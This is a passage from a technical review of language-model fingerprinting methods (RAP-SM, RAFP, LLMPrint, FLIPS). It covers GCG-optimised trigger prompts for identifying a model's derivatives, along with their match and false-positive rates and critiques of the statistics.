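| Llama 2 after PPO (policy model) | 80 | 96 |
| Llama 2 after DPO | 34 | 82 |
| Chinese Llama 2 | 8 | 60 |
| WizardMath | 30 | 58 |
| Vicuna | 14 | 56 |
| Llama 2 Finance | 2 | 16 |
| Code Llama | 0 | 12 |
| Llemma | 2 | 4 |
| Unrelated models, average | 0.3 | 3.5 |
| Unrelated models, highest | 2 | 8 |

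PPO and DPO are two ways of training a model on preferences. The PPO model scored about the same as the reference model with either set of triggers, so PPO training had presumably changed the model little. The gains on the DPO, Chinese and Vicuna models are large and hard to explain by chance.

False positives rose as well, from an average of 0.3 per cent to 3.5 per cent. The highest rate was 8 per cent, on Alibaba's unrelated Qwen2.5-7B. Code Llama scored only slightly higher, at 12 per cent, and Llemma, a mathematical model trained from Code Llama, scored below 8 per cent. The rates come in steps of 2 per cent, which suggests that there were 50 triggers, and that Code Llama matched six and Qwen four. Very long further training is therefore still a problem for lineage tests, as it was for ProFLingo.

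Adding a derivative model and templates to the search raised the match rate on Llama 2 7B itself from 78 to 98 per cent, although a second model might be expected to make the search harder. Much of the gain apparently came from the templates, since adding only templates gave 90 per cent and adding only derivatives gave 83 per cent. When the team replaced the derivative with EvoLLM, an unrelated model, only 2 per cent of the triggers worked on Llama 2. *SRAF* presents this as a check that the fingerprints are specific to a family, but the evidence is weak, because a trigger that fails on its own reference model would be expected to fail on other models too. The result does suggest that the search finds common solutions much more easily within a family than across families.

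The choice of shadow model strongly affected which models the triggers worked on. Triggers optimised jointly with a finance model worked 94 per cent of the time on that model and 4 per cent of the time on Code Llama. Using Code Llama as the shadow model instead gave 80 per cent on Code Llama and poor results on finance models. Similarity of weights was a poor guide to which shadow model would work well. By one measure, WizardMath's weights were almost identical to those of Llama 2, but triggers made with it averaged less than 10 per cent on fine-tuned models. Triggers made with the pruned model, which had a similarity of about 0.6, averaged about 22 per cent.

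The team suspects that pruning pushes the search towards features common to the whole family, but admits it has no theoretical explanation. Part of the reason may simply be that a shadow model nearly identical to the reference model has nearly the same gradient, so adding it roughly doubles the original loss and gives the search little new information.

The benefit extends beyond Llama 2. On Qwen2.5-14B, joint optimisation with a pruned model and two templates raised the match rate from 18 to 62 per cent on the Coder version and from 22 to 68 per cent on the Math version. These figures are encouraging because long further training had moved the weights of such versions far from their base models. On Mistral's Ministral-3-8B, the rate for a reasoning version rose from 18 to 68 per cent. But the team reports these rates only for models in the same family. Without false positive rates for the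 new triggers, it is unclear how strong a match would be as evidence. Joint optimisation also improved ProFLingo's triggers, for example from 20 to 44 per cent on Code Llama.

System prompts had been TRAP's main weakness. Across nine system prompts, the joint triggers worked between 72 and 96 per cent of the time. The lowest rate was with a tax assistant prompt, at 72 per cent, compared with 18 per cent for single-model triggers. The tax prompt in *SRAF* tells the model to give tax guidance and to add that it is not legal advice. Unlike Gubri and colleagues' version, it doesn't restrict the model to tax questions. The result therefore shows that the triggers can work with extra text in front of them, but not that they work on a model told to refuse unrelated requests.

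Pruning the suspect model disabled more of the joint triggers than most fine-tuning did. Seventy-eight per cent of the triggers still worked after 5 per cent of the parameters were removed at random, and 38 per cent worked after 10 per cent were removed. Almost none worked after pruning with either of two structured methods that remove parts of the network according to the size of their weights.

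### Why merging does little harm

Merging was one of the changes for which RAP-SM's results looked best, but no merge in the test could have diluted the fingerprint much, because the models being merged already shared it. The team merged models in varying proportions with WizardMath, a derivative of Llama 2, and the match rate stayed nearly flat across the ratios. Before any merging, 63 per cent of the triggers worked on WizardMath.

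Simple arithmetic shows why this is the usual situation. Let *θ*₀ be the weights of the reference model, and let *τ*₁ and *τ*₂ be the changes that two developers made to it by fine-tuning. A merge with proportions *α* and 1 − *α* has the weights

*α*(*θ*₀ + *τ*₁) + (1 − *α*)(*θ*₀ + *τ*₂) = *θ*₀ + *ατ*₁ + (1 − *α*)*τ*₂.

Averaging two models fine-tuned from *θ*₀ keeps the full contribution of the original weights and shrinks only the changes made by fine-tuning. A fingerprint found in *θ*₀ should therefore survive merging if it survived both rounds of fine-tuning, although exceptions are possible because a merged network's behaviour isn't a simple average of the two models' behaviour. Merging with a model from another lineage would dilute the fingerprint, but averaging the weights of independently trained models seldom gives a working model. RAP-SM's test was therefore easy, though probably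 realistic.

When an owner inserts a mark by changing the weights, the mark becomes part of *τ*₁, and merging does weaken it. *FPEdit* (2025) describes such a mark, made by editing a small part of the model. It worked at least 99 per cent of the time when a clean model contributed up to 20 per cent of the merge, but 58 per cent of the time when the clean model contributed 30 per cent. How quickly merging weakens a mark may depend on how the owner inserts it. *DNF* (2026) reports that a trained-in mark with two nested triggers is relatively robust to merging.

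*SRAF* tested merges of WizardMath with the original Llama 2 7B, made by eight methods. The original has no fine-tuning changes, so a plain average of the two models would undo part of WizardMath's fine-tuning. This probably explains why a merge by task arithmetic, which adds up weighted changes, matched 94 per cent of the joint triggers, while WizardMath alone matched 58 per cent. The lowest rates, between 52 and 62 per cent, came from DARE and DELLA, which discard some of the changes before combining the rest. A company would more likely merge two fine-tuned models to combine their skills, which would be a harder test.

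The tests also included FuseLLM-7B, which matched 88 per cent of the joint triggers. Its developers trained Llama 2 on the combined predictions of three models with different designs instead of averaging weights. Because the training started from Llama 2's weights, the result is evidence about fine-tuning on other models' predictions, not about ordinary merging.

### Using the model's own answer as the target

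RAP-SM forces the model to give an answer that somebody else chose, as TRAP and ProFLingo do. Tsai and colleagues let the model choose. RAFP creates a trigger in three steps:

1. The program builds a prompt out of improbable tokens. It draws the first few at random and then uses *bottom-k sampling*, which picks each further token from the *k* tokens that the model considers least likely to come next. In the implementation, *k* is 2,000 and the prompt has 32 tokens.
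2. It gives this prompt to the reference model and records the answer that results from always taking the most probable token. The recorded answer, nine tokens long in the implementation, becomes the target.
3. It runs GCG on the prompt to make the recorded answer more probable, while the answer itself stays fixed.

The resulting trigger contains no question at all. The published example strings together fragments of Russian, Chinese, Korean and English. In the multi-task version, the third step sums the log-probability over several derivatives and several system prompts:

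max_x Σ_{m∈M} Σ_{h∈H} log *p*_m(*y* | *h*, *x*),

where *x* is the prompt, *h* a system prompt from the set *H* and *y* the recorded answer. Tsai and colleagues also keep the search going after its first success, until it has succeeded 20 times, because triggers from the first success often failed on derivatives.

GCG can preserve a model's own answer more easily than it can force a foreign one, because the model already gives its own answer when the search starts. Suppose each of the nine tokens in the recorded answer has a probability of 0.4 and is the most probable at its position. The loss is then −9 ln 0.4 = 8.2, and the model already outputs the target. If each token of a foreign answer has a probability of one in 1,000, the loss starts at 62.2, and the search must first make all nine tokens the most probable at their positions. A derivative starts from the same weights, so at least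 part of the recorded answer will often still be its most probable output. GCG then only has to raise the probability of tokens that are already the most probable, or nearly so.

A forced answer is probably also easier to remove. It appears only while the optimised string overrides the model's usual preference, and a small change in the weights can stop the string from doing so.

Without TRAP's random draw, however, the examiner no longer knows the chance of a coincidental match. A model may answer gibberish with something unusual, or with a stock reply such as "I don't understand", which many chat models would also give. RAFP therefore checks each trigger on unrelated models and rejects it if they give the same answer.

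An improbable prompt isn't guaranteed to be unique to one model either. Tsai and colleagues compared the 2,000 least probable tokens of three models and describe the overlap between lineages as extremely small, but this holds only for Llama 3, whose list had almost nothing in common with the other two. Llama 2 and Mistral 7B shared about 1,200 of the 2,000 tokens, a Jaccard similarity (shared tokens divided by all tokens on either list) of 0.43, so a prompt that is improbable for one may well be improbable for the other.

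### Results on models fine-tuned for the experiment

Tsai and colleagues made ten triggers for each of four reference models: Llama 2 in two sizes, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. When the search used two shadow models, every trigger worked on its reference model. They then fine-tuned each model separately on five public datasets of general instructions, conversations and programming, with three passes over each dataset. They reported match rates of 93 to 100 per cent after fine-tuning.

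Those averages include the unmodified reference model, which raises them slightly. The next table shows the detailed scores for full fine-tuning, averaged over only the five fine-tuned versions, with zero, one or two shadow models in the search.

| Reference model | No shadow model (%) | One (%) | Two (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 94 | 96 | 100 |
| Llama 2 13B | 84 | 92 | 92 |
| Llama 3 8B | 76 | 88 | 100 |
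| Mistral 7B | 100 | 92 | 100 |

Shadow models helped most on Llama 3 8B. On Mistral 7B, every trigger worked without one, and adding a single shadow model lowered the average because only 60 per cent of triggers then worked on one of the five versions. Even without shadow models, RAFP's triggers did far better than plain GCG with a preset target, whose reported averages were 23 to 63 per cent, so much of the improvement must come from other parts of the method. The comparison can't show which parts, because RAFP changes the target, the starting prompt and the length of the search at once.

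Ten triggers are a small sample, and ten successes out of ten rule out only true match rates below about 74 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. The test models also overlapped with those used in the search, because Tsai and colleagues used shadow models fine-tuned on the same five datasets. A trigger made with two shadow models was therefore scored on five kinds of fine-tuning, two of which had been used to make it. *SRAF*'s finance and programming examples show how much this overlap can matter, since a trigger can work very well on its own shadow model and fail on another derivative.

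Tsai and colleagues avoided this problem in a smaller experiment. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on three datasets in succession and took the shadow models only from the other two. Triggers made without a shadow model worked 88 per cent of the time after the first round, 75 per cent after the second and 62.5 per cent after the third. With one or two shadow models, all triggers survived all three rounds. This is the best evidence that joint optimisation itself makes RAFP more robust, although it comes from only one reference model.

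The triggers also kept working under some changes in how a service runs the model. Tsai and colleagues optimised them on the Llama 2 and Vicuna prompt templates, then tested them on three others. With those three, 80 to 100 per cent of the triggers worked on the reference model and 70 to 100 per cent on a fine-tuned version. All triggers worked at temperatures up to 0.7, and slightly fewer worked above 0.8.

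Quantisation to 8 bits per weight had little effect on the match rate, but quantisation to 4 bits reduced it sharply. Tsai and colleagues point out that the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, also fell sharply at 4 bits, so a thief would lose much of the model's value. That argument depends on the quantisation method, because good methods lose little accuracy at 4 bits, which is why many people use 4-bit models on cheap hardware. A test with one of those methods would be more informative.

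### Uneven results on published derivatives

Tsai and colleagues also tested the Llama 2 7B triggers on nine derivatives from Hugging Face. This test is closer to what an examiner faces, because other people had chosen the data, training method and prompt template.

| Suspect model | No shadow model (%) | One (%) | Two (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELYZA Japanese Llama 2 | 0 | 80 | 100 |
| Llama 2 DPO, full version | 80 | 100 | 100 |
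| Llama 2 Chinese chat | 0 | 20 | 80 |
| Llama 2 chat | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| Llama 2 Spanish | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Orca 2 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Llama 2 DPO v0.1 | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Tulu 2 DPO | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Meditron (medical) | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Average | 18 | 36 | 60 |

The advantage of using shadow models is much clearer here than in the controlled experiment. Triggers made on the reference model alone all failed on five of the nine derivatives, while every derivative responded to at least some of the triggers made with two shadow models. But on average only 60 per cent of the triggers made with two shadow models worked, and only 20 per cent on Meditron, compared with 93 to 100 per cent in the experiment. The experiment's fine-tuning, three passes over a small dataset, evidently changed models less than many developers do.

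Models that sample by default got five attempts at each trigger, and one success counted as a match, a rule similar to the one in ProFLingo's tests. Some of the lower scores may therefore reflect triggers that rarely work on a single attempt.

None of the triggers worked on any of five unrelated models, including Guanaco-7B, the source of most of TRAP's false positives. This looks better than the result for the joint triggers in *SRAF*, which matched 3.5 per cent of the time on unrelated models, but the sample is small. If each unrelated model received ten triggers, there were no matches in 50 trials, and the average match rate could still be as high as about 6 per cent.

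This uncertainty matters because Tsai and colleagues count a derivative as identified if any trigger matches. If an unrelated model had a 1 per cent chance of matching each of ten triggers, and the matches were independent, it would match at least one about 10 per cent of the time. Requiring two matches would reduce this to about 0.4 per cent, but the examiner would then need more than ten triggers to recognise derivatives like Meditron reliably.

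### The lemma on rare prompts

RAFP starts from improbable prompts because ordinary fine-tuning data contains nothing like them. Tsai and colleagues argue that fine-tuning on such data should therefore leave the model's answers to these prompts mostly unchanged, and the revised paper supports this with a lemma.

The argument concerns a single training step. Let *f* be a trigger with its recorded answer, and let *z*₁, …, *z*ₙ be *n* fine-tuning examples. Training with a learning rate *η* moves the weights against the average gradient of the loss on these examples. To a first approximation, the loss on *f* then changes by

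Δℓ(*f*) ≈ −(*η*/*n*) Σᵢ ∇ℓ(*f*) · ∇ℓ(*z*ᵢ).

The product of the two gradients estimates how much learning one example affects another. Learning *z*ᵢ makes the recorded answer more probable if the product is positive and less probable if it is negative. Researchers also use this approximation to predict which earlier examples a model will forget, as in *Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low-rank Example Associations* (2024).

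Now let *ε* be the *rare mass*, the probability that a fine-tuning example comes from the same rare region of text as the trigger. Let *B* be the largest possible size of a gradient product. If the products with all other examples average to about zero, then with probability at least 1 − *δ* the change is bounded by an expression of the form

|Δℓ(*f*)| ≤ *ηB* [*ε* + √(2 ln(2/*δ*) / *n*)].

The first term covers the few examples that resemble the trigger, all of which might push against the recorded answer. The second covers sampling error. Even if the products average zero over all possible data, they will not average exactly zero over the *n* examples used.

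Only the first term depends on rarity, and in practice it is the smaller one. With *n* = 1,000, *δ* = 0.05 and a rare mass of 0.001, the first term is 0.001 and the second about 0.086. If the trigger came from a region ten times as common, with a mass of 0.01, the total would rise only from 0.087 to 0.096. The bound is therefore almost the same for gibberish as for a question on a subject that makes up 1 per cent of the data. Reducing the second term to 0.001 would take about 7.4 million examples.

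So the lemma depends mainly on the premise that the gradient products average near zero, which appears in the proof but is not one of the lemma's two stated assumptions. If the average were one tenth of *B*, it would add 0.1 to the bracket, more than both existing terms together.

The average may not be so close to zero, because every prompt passes through the same weights and usually the same template, and fine-tuning often changes how a model begins all its answers. The rapid early decline of ProFLingo's triggers suggests an effect of this kind. Unfamiliar wording also does not guarantee a small product. *GradientSpace* (2025) compared 500 pairs of sentences on Llama 2 7B and found that the similarity of two inputs did not predict the similarity of their gradients. Those were ordinary sentences, so the finding may not apply to gibberish. A direct test would compute the products between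 RAFP triggers and real fine-tuning examples and compare them with the products for ordinary prompts. With open weights, this would take little compute.

Real fine-tuning also takes many steps. Three passes over 15,000 examples in batches of 100 make 450 steps. Random pushes partly cancel, so over those steps their combined effect grows only about 21-fold, roughly the square root of the number of steps, while a push in a constant direction grows 450-fold. An average push only slightly different from zero could therefore do serious damage by the end of a run, even if it hardly matters in a single step.

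The gradients also change during training, which the lemma does not cover. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) cites evidence that the relative influence of one example on another stays roughly stable while a language model is fine-tuned. If that holds for rare prompts, a trigger that the first step barely affects should keep working for some time, while one that the first step weakens would continue to weaken.

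A bound on the loss guarantees the recorded answer only if it keeps the loss low enough. Software that always picks the most probable token is certain to give that answer as long as the whole answer has a probability above one half, or a loss below ln 2 ≈ 0.69. If GCG has brought a trigger's loss down to 0.1, the loss can rise by 0.59 before the answer is at risk, compared with only 0.09 for a trigger that starts at 0.6. How far the search lowers the loss may therefore matter as much as how rare the prompt is.

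The lemma proves that one small training step does little harm to a trigger if the gradient products already average near zero. It does not prove that rarity makes them average near zero, or that a trigger will survive a complete fine-tuning run. The evidence for survival is experimental. *SeedPrints* offers some independent support for the idea that a model's quirks can persist. It reports that a model's random starting weights give it biases towards certain tokens, and that these biases remain measurable throughout training. The support is limited because these are general biases, whereas a trigger must produce one exact answer to one strange prompt.

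Tsai and colleagues' own baseline suggests that a trigger needs more than rarity to survive fine-tuning. Their plain GCG triggers were also random-looking strings that fine-tuning data would not contain, but their answers were preset. A quarter of the triggers worked on Llama 2 7B before fine-tuning, a fifth after one round and none after two.

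## LLMPrint, 2025 to 2026: many small preferences in place of one forced answer

A trigger with a fixed answer fails if fine-tuning changes even one token of that answer. LLMPrint, which Hu and colleagues at Duke University and Ant Group proposed in September 2025, instead uses 300 suffixes, each of which makes the reference model slightly more likely to begin its answer with one word than with another, for example "lion" rather than "wolf". One such preference is weak evidence, since an unrelated model has about an even chance of sharing it. The fingerprint is the pattern of all 300. A derivative can lose some of these preferences and still be identified, as long as it keeps noticeably more of them than an unrelated model would share by chance. Hu and colleagues published a revised version at ACL, a major conference on language processing, in July 2026.

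Every prompt starts with the instruction "Randomly output a word from your vocabulary", followed by a 20-token suffix. The word pairs come from a list of 400 common words in 20 categories, such as animals, drinks and sports. Both words in a pair belong to the same category, and each must be a single token for the reference model. When Hu and colleagues drew pairs from the whole vocabulary instead, the share of fine-tuned Llama 3 derivatives they detected fell from 95.6 to 80.0 per cent. One of two random tokens is often so much more probable than the other that no suffix can balance them.

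### A loss that favours close calls

The search is GCG with 1,000 steps per pair and a new loss. Let *z*⁺ and *z*⁻ be the *logits* of the two words, which are the scores a model computes before it converts them into probabilities. A word whose logit is higher by *d* is e^*d* times as probable. With *d* = *z*⁺ − *z*⁻, the loss is

*L* = log(1 + e^(−*d*)) + *α*|*d*| + *β* max(0, log Σ e^(*z*ₖ) − *z*⁺),

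where the sum covers every token except the two words.

The logarithm at the start is the preference term, which falls as the chosen word becomes more likely relative to the other word. The margin penalty, *α*|*d*|, grows with the gap between the two words and so keeps that gap small. The last term applies only when all other tokens together are more likely than the chosen word. It keeps the pair among the model's most likely tokens, because a preference between two words that the model almost never produces would be hard to observe and easy to disturb.

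Hu and colleagues set *α* to 0.5 and *β* to 1. At that value of *α*, the sum of the preference term and the margin penalty is smallest at a tie, where *d* is zero. A margin of 0.5 in favour of the chosen word raises the sum by 0.03, while a margin of 0.5 against it raises the sum by 0.53, so the search should end with margins that are small and mostly positive. For *α* below 0.5, the sum is smallest at a margin of ln((1 − *α*)/*α*), which is 1.39 for *α* = 0.2.

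The table shows one pair of words with invented logits. "Other tokens" is the logarithm of the sum in the last term, which puts the combined weight of all other tokens on the same scale as the two words' logits.

| State of the suffix | "lion" | "wolf" | Other tokens | Preference term | Margin penalty | Other-token term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the search | 4.0 | 6.0 | 9.0 | 2.13 | 1.00 | 5.00 | 8.13 |
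| Narrow preference | 10.3 | 10.0 | 9.5 | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Forced answer | 15.0 | 10.0 | 9.5 | 0.01 | 2.50 | 0 | 2.51 |

At the start, the model is more likely to begin with "wolf" than with "lion", but usually begins with neither. With the narrow preference, it begins with "lion" 46 per cent of the time, with "wolf" 34 per cent and with something else 20 per cent. TRAP or ProFLingo would aim for the forced answer, where the model begins with "lion" about 99 per cent of the time. The margin penalty makes the forced answer score much worse than the narrow preference under LLMPrint's loss.

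### Why a small margin helps, and what it costs

The reasoning resembles that of IPGuard, which placed its test pictures near a classifier's decision boundary. Where the reference model gives two words nearly equal probability, an unrelated model will favor one or the other according to its own biases.

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) provide independent evidence for this in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*. They look for near-ties to detect when a provider has changed a model. They send very short prompts at temperature zero and keep those that produce more than one first token. On commercial services, a prompt that was tied for one provider's copy of a model was more likely to be tied for another provider's copy of the same model, with an odds ratio of 2.40, where 1 means no association. Between different models, the ratio was 1.07.

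The same work shows how sensitive near-ties are to fine-tuning. On nine open models, they revealed a single step of it with an area under the ROC curve of 0.87. That sensitivity is ideal for detecting any change, but it is a drawback in a lineage test, which has to tolerate thousands of such steps. In the worked example, fine-tuning that lowers the logit of "lion" by 0.4 reverses the narrow preference but leaves the forced answer unchanged.

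LLMPrint can tolerate losing many preferences because it uses 300 of them. If fine-tuning shifts each margin at random, with a standard deviation of 1, a preference with a margin of 0.3 survives 62 per cent of the time. An unrelated model would agree 50 per cent of the time, and a difference of 12 points is easy to see in 300 trials. The experiments with *α* are consistent with this explanation. Very small values, which allow wide margins, raised the false positive rate, and very large values lowered the true positive rate.

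A variant that optimised each suffix for a single word instead of a pair produced false positives in 86 per cent of cases. A likely reason is that a suffix can raise the probability of "lion" by hinting at animals, which works on many models. When both words in a pair are animals, the hint raises the probability of both, so its effect on which one the model prefers largely cancels out.

Wu, Bai and colleagues (2026) made the opposite choice in *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification*. They start from multiple-choice questions and use GCG to push the reference model from its normal answer to a letter it would hardly ever give. A trigger qualifies only if the letter is improbable without the optimised text and probable with it, by at least the same minimum log-odds in each case. With a minimum of 2, the letter's probability must rise from at most 12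 per cent to at least 88 per cent. The method identified derivatives with an average area under the ROC curve of 0.986 on four model families. Wu and colleagues did not test LLMPrint, but they too found that very strong triggers begin to work on unrelated models, and they advise stopping the search at an intermediate strength.

### From 300 preferences to a verdict

The examiner turns the preferences into a string of 300 bits. Each bit is 1 if the model prefers the chosen word and 0 if it prefers the rival. A suspect model's score is the share of its bits that match the reference model's.

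With grey-box access, the examiner reads the probabilities of both words from a single query per prompt, or 300 queries in all. Many services return only the 20 most probable tokens. On Llama 3, this restriction did not change detection of fine-tuned derivatives, but it lowered detection of quantised ones from 87.5 to 83.3 per cent, a difference of one model out of 24. The published rule for a word missing from the list can't be right as written, because it assigns a log-probability of 0, which corresponds to certainty, and so would rank a missing word above any listed word.

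If the examiner can see only the model's text output, they send each prompt 100 times and count how often the answer starts with each word. This takes 30,000 queries and roughly a million input tokens. The price is modest because each answer needs just one token, but the traffic is easy to notice. Sampling also adds errors. In the worked example, "wolf" would outnumber "lion" in about 8 per cent of sets of 100 answers, even on the unmodified reference model.

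Adding up weak signals can produce evidence as strong as one good trigger. If derivatives agree on 60 per cent of bits and unrelated models on 50, each agreement multiplies the odds of descent by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 and each disagreement by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. A suspect that agrees on 180 of 300 bits then has a combined factor of

1.2¹⁸⁰ × 0.8¹²⁰ ≈ 420,

close to the factor of 475 for a single match with TRAP. This assumes independent bits, but several pairs share a word, so a model that is fond of "cat" will favour it in more than one contest.

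Hu and colleagues therefore measure chance agreement by scoring 13 unrelated models. They declare a match when a suspect model's score reaches *μ* + 1.64*σ*, where *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of the 13 scores. If the 13 models averaged 50 per cent with a standard deviation of 5 points, the threshold would be 58.2 per cent, or 175 bits out of 300. If each bit were an independent coin flip, the standard deviation would be only 2.9 points and the threshold would be 165 bits.

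### Results on five reference models

The main experiment used popular derivatives from Hugging Face, of which 463 had been fine-tuned or otherwise trained further and 230 had been quantised. The table shows the share that LLMPrint recognised.

| Reference model | Further trained: number | Grey-box (%) | Black-box (%) | Quantised: number | Grey-box (%) | Black-box (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
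| Llama 3 8B | 90 | 95.6 | 94.4 | 24 | 87.5 | 83.3 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 103 | 90.3 | 89.3 | 64 | 90.6 | 98.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 48 | 95.8 | 93.8 | 69 | 95.7 | 81.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 102 | 95.1 | 96.1 | 63 | 95.2 | 88.9 |
| SmolLM2 135M | 120 | 96.7 | 86.7 | 10 | 90.0 | 90.0 |

False positives never exceeded 0.6 per cent with grey-box access or 1.5 per cent with text only. The test was much larger than those of ProFLingo and RAFP, and other developers had made all the derivatives. The revised work added two larger reference models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and Microsoft's Phi-4-14B, and 70 merged models. LLMPrint recognised 64 of the merged models (91 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 83 to 96).

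Quantisation normally changes a model less than further training does, yet for Llama 3 the quantised copies were harder to recognise than the fine-tuned ones. Some of the popular quantised files may have been made from fine-tuned models, and so have undergone both changes. For Mistral, LLMPrint identified 63 of 64 quantised copies from sampled text but only 58 from exact probabilities, although sampling gives a noisier measure of the same preferences. The threshold for sampled text was probably more lenient, since it also accepted two unrelated models as matches, while the threshold for exact probabilities accepted none.

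The missed derivatives tended to score worse than their reference model on general tests. Across three benchmarks, the largest drop for each missed Mistral derivative averaged about 20 percentage points. Hu and colleagues attribute the misses to degraded models rather than to a flaw in the fingerprint. But the missed derivatives of DeepSeek's model lost only 5 to 6 points, and the paper gives no comparable figures for the derivatives that LLMPrint recognised. A model trained for one narrow task may also be valuable even if it does badly on general tests.

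These results depend on the optimised suffixes. When a hand-written prompt-injection template (text that tries to override a model's instructions) replaced them, the test recognised only one of the 90 further-trained Llama derivatives. A plain command to prefer a word probably also works on unrelated models, which raises the threshold so high that almost no derivative passes.

The false positive rates were measured on models from only a few lineages. For Llama 3, none of the 579 unrelated models produced a false match with either kind of access, but all 579 descend from the other four reference models. If Mistral's original weights don't match Llama's fingerprint, most of the 167 Mistral derivatives won't match it either.

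Comparing two of the five lineages helps show whether a shared vocabulary produces false matches. DeepSeek's model was built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 series, which has nearly the same vocabulary as Qwen3. With Qwen3 as the reference and text-only access, LLMPrint wrongly accepted about six further-trained models. Even if all six belonged to the DeepSeek lineage, they would be only 6 per cent of its 102 members in that test, so a shared vocabulary alone evidently does not make two models agree.

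### How much 13 models can show

The multiplier 1.64 marks off the top 5 per cent of a normal distribution whose mean and standard deviation are known exactly, but thirteen scores give only estimates of both. Because of this uncertainty, a new unrelated model would pass about 7 per cent of the time on average, even if the scores follow a normal distribution.

Any particular threshold may be much further off. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from 0.72 to 1.65 times the estimate. If the true value is at the upper end, about 16 per cent of unrelated models would pass. To be 95 per cent confident that no more than 5 per cent pass, an examiner with 13 models needs a multiplier of about 2.67. In the earlier example, this raises the threshold from 58.2 to 63.4 per cent.

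Thirteen models also give little information about the shape of the upper tail, where false accusations arise. The chance that 13 randomly chosen models include none from the top 5 per cent is 0.95¹³, or 51 per cent. An examiner would need 59 models for a 95 per cent chance of including at least one.

The 13 models were not chosen at random either. They come from seven families, with three Qwen models and two each from Gemma, Phi, OPT and GPT-2, so they provide less information than 13 independent models would. Several, including GPT-2 and its distilled version, are also small or old. A company accused of copying a model is more likely to run a recent chat model, and recent chat models may resemble one another more closely than they resemble GPT-2. The single-word experiment shows how badly a threshold can fail, because its false positive rate was 86 per cent when it should have been near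 5 per cent, if Hu and colleagues recalibrated the threshold on the same 13 models.

The low false positive rates in the main experiment are better evidence than the threshold's theoretical rate of 5 per cent, but they also come from few lineages. Before making a public accusation, an examiner should score the suspect's closest known competitors directly, just as TRAP's suffixes needed testing on Guanaco-7B.

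### Ties, extra queries and an improbable distance

In the text-only test, the false positive rate on further-trained models rose from 0 at 100 queries per prompt to 9.3 per cent at 200, or about 35 of 373 models. Hu and colleagues attribute the rise to spurious agreement caused by excessive sampling, but more queries should make the test more accurate, because sampling noise shrinks and the counts approach the true probabilities. The results should then approach those with grey-box access, where Llama 3 had no false positives.

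The way the published rule treats ties may explain it. A bit is 1 if the chosen word appears at least as often as its rival, so if a suspect model outputs neither word, the two tie at zero and the bit is 1. Since the search pushes nearly all the reference model's bits towards 1, a chat model that starts every answer with "Sure" would match almost the whole fingerprint.

The reported distances between fingerprints conflict with this, averaging 0.40 for derivatives and 0.86 for unrelated models. If distance means the share of bits that differ, a model that chose at random within each pair would average 0.5. A distance of 0.86 would mean that unrelated models reliably prefer the opposite word, which is hard to explain when the examiner chose the words' order at random. Under the published tie rule, models without such a bias should average at most 0.5, because every tie counts as agreement.

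The figure makes sense if the software counted ties as disagreements. An unrelated model that outputs neither word on 72 per cent of the prompts and splits evenly between the two words on the rest would have a distance of 0.72 + 0.14 = 0.86. Doubling the number of queries would then break some ties at random and raise the model's agreement. If the threshold came from the tests with 100 queries, more unrelated models would pass. This is a conjecture, but anyone with the released code could check it by counting the ties.

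It would also change what the text-only test measures. Much of the evidence would come from whether a model outputs either word at all, rather than from which one it prefers. That evidence is legitimate because the loss pushes both words above all other tokens in the reference model. Recording "neither" as a third outcome would preserve it without counting it as a preference, but would also make the test vulnerable to any system prompt that changes how answers begin.

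Reasoning models pose a further problem when a service hides the reasoning, because the examiner then never sees the first token. Chauvin and colleagues therefore could not apply their first-token method to GPT-OSS-20B on Amazon's Bedrock service. LLMPrint would face the same obstacle there, regardless of its results on the open weights.

### Cost and an outside test

Optimizing 300 suffixes for 1,000 steps each, with GCG's usual 512 candidates per step, takes about 154 million evaluations of the reference model, twice as many as TRAP's 100 suffixes require. The need for this much computation has discouraged full replication.

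In *Stemma*, Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026) estimated that running LLMPrint as published on their 14 reference models in three settings would take more than 240 GPU-days, or nearly six for each model in each setting. They instead used 100 word pairs and 200 steps, which reduced the search to a fifteenth of its published size. This reduced version was barely better than guessing, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.516 across 770 pairs of models. With false positives limited to 1 per cent, it recognised 7 of 98 true relationships.

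Part of the failure came from prompt templates. For pretrained reference models, Zhang and colleagues optimised the suffixes on plain text but sent them to most suspects inside a chat template, and the area under the curve was 0.428. For instruction-tuned reference models, which had a chat template from the start, it was 0.615. When every model received plain text, the overall area rose to 0.625, with 8 of 98 relationships recognised. Another method in the same test, which compares next words on thousands of ordinary prompts, reached 0.988 under those conditions, so the relationships were detectable.

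The shorter search is probably the main reason for the rest. Hu and colleagues found that detection rises quickly with the number of prompts and levels off at about 300, so using 100 should weaken the test without ruining it. Stopping after 200 steps may do more damage, because there are few answers to count if a suffix has not yet made its two words more likely than all others. The result therefore shows that LLMPrint needs its full number of prompts and search steps, and that a mismatch between templates can erase the signal, but it doesn't refute the published detection rates. LLMPrint could include several templates in its search, as RAFP does.

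### Weak signals without a search

Other researchers have built fingerprints from many weak signals without optimising prompts. *FLIPS* (Richardeau, Dashyan and colleagues, 2026) asks a model for a random sequence built from two words, such as "car" and "sun", and converts the answer into zeros and ones. It then computes 57 statistics, many of them from a standard set of tests for random number generators, and trains a classifier on the results. Given 32 answers, the classifier picked the right configuration from 237 candidates 77 per cent of the time.

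Those 237 configurations came from only 25 models, run with different temperatures, system prompts and levels of quantisation. FLIPS is designed to distinguish between them, because a regulator may want to know whether a service still runs the exact configuration that passed an audit. An owner tracing derivatives needs a fingerprint that stays the same across these settings. The classifier was also poor at detecting configurations it had never seen. When a tenth of the configurations were new, it flagged 41 per cent of the new ones, and only 23 per cent of its flags were correct.

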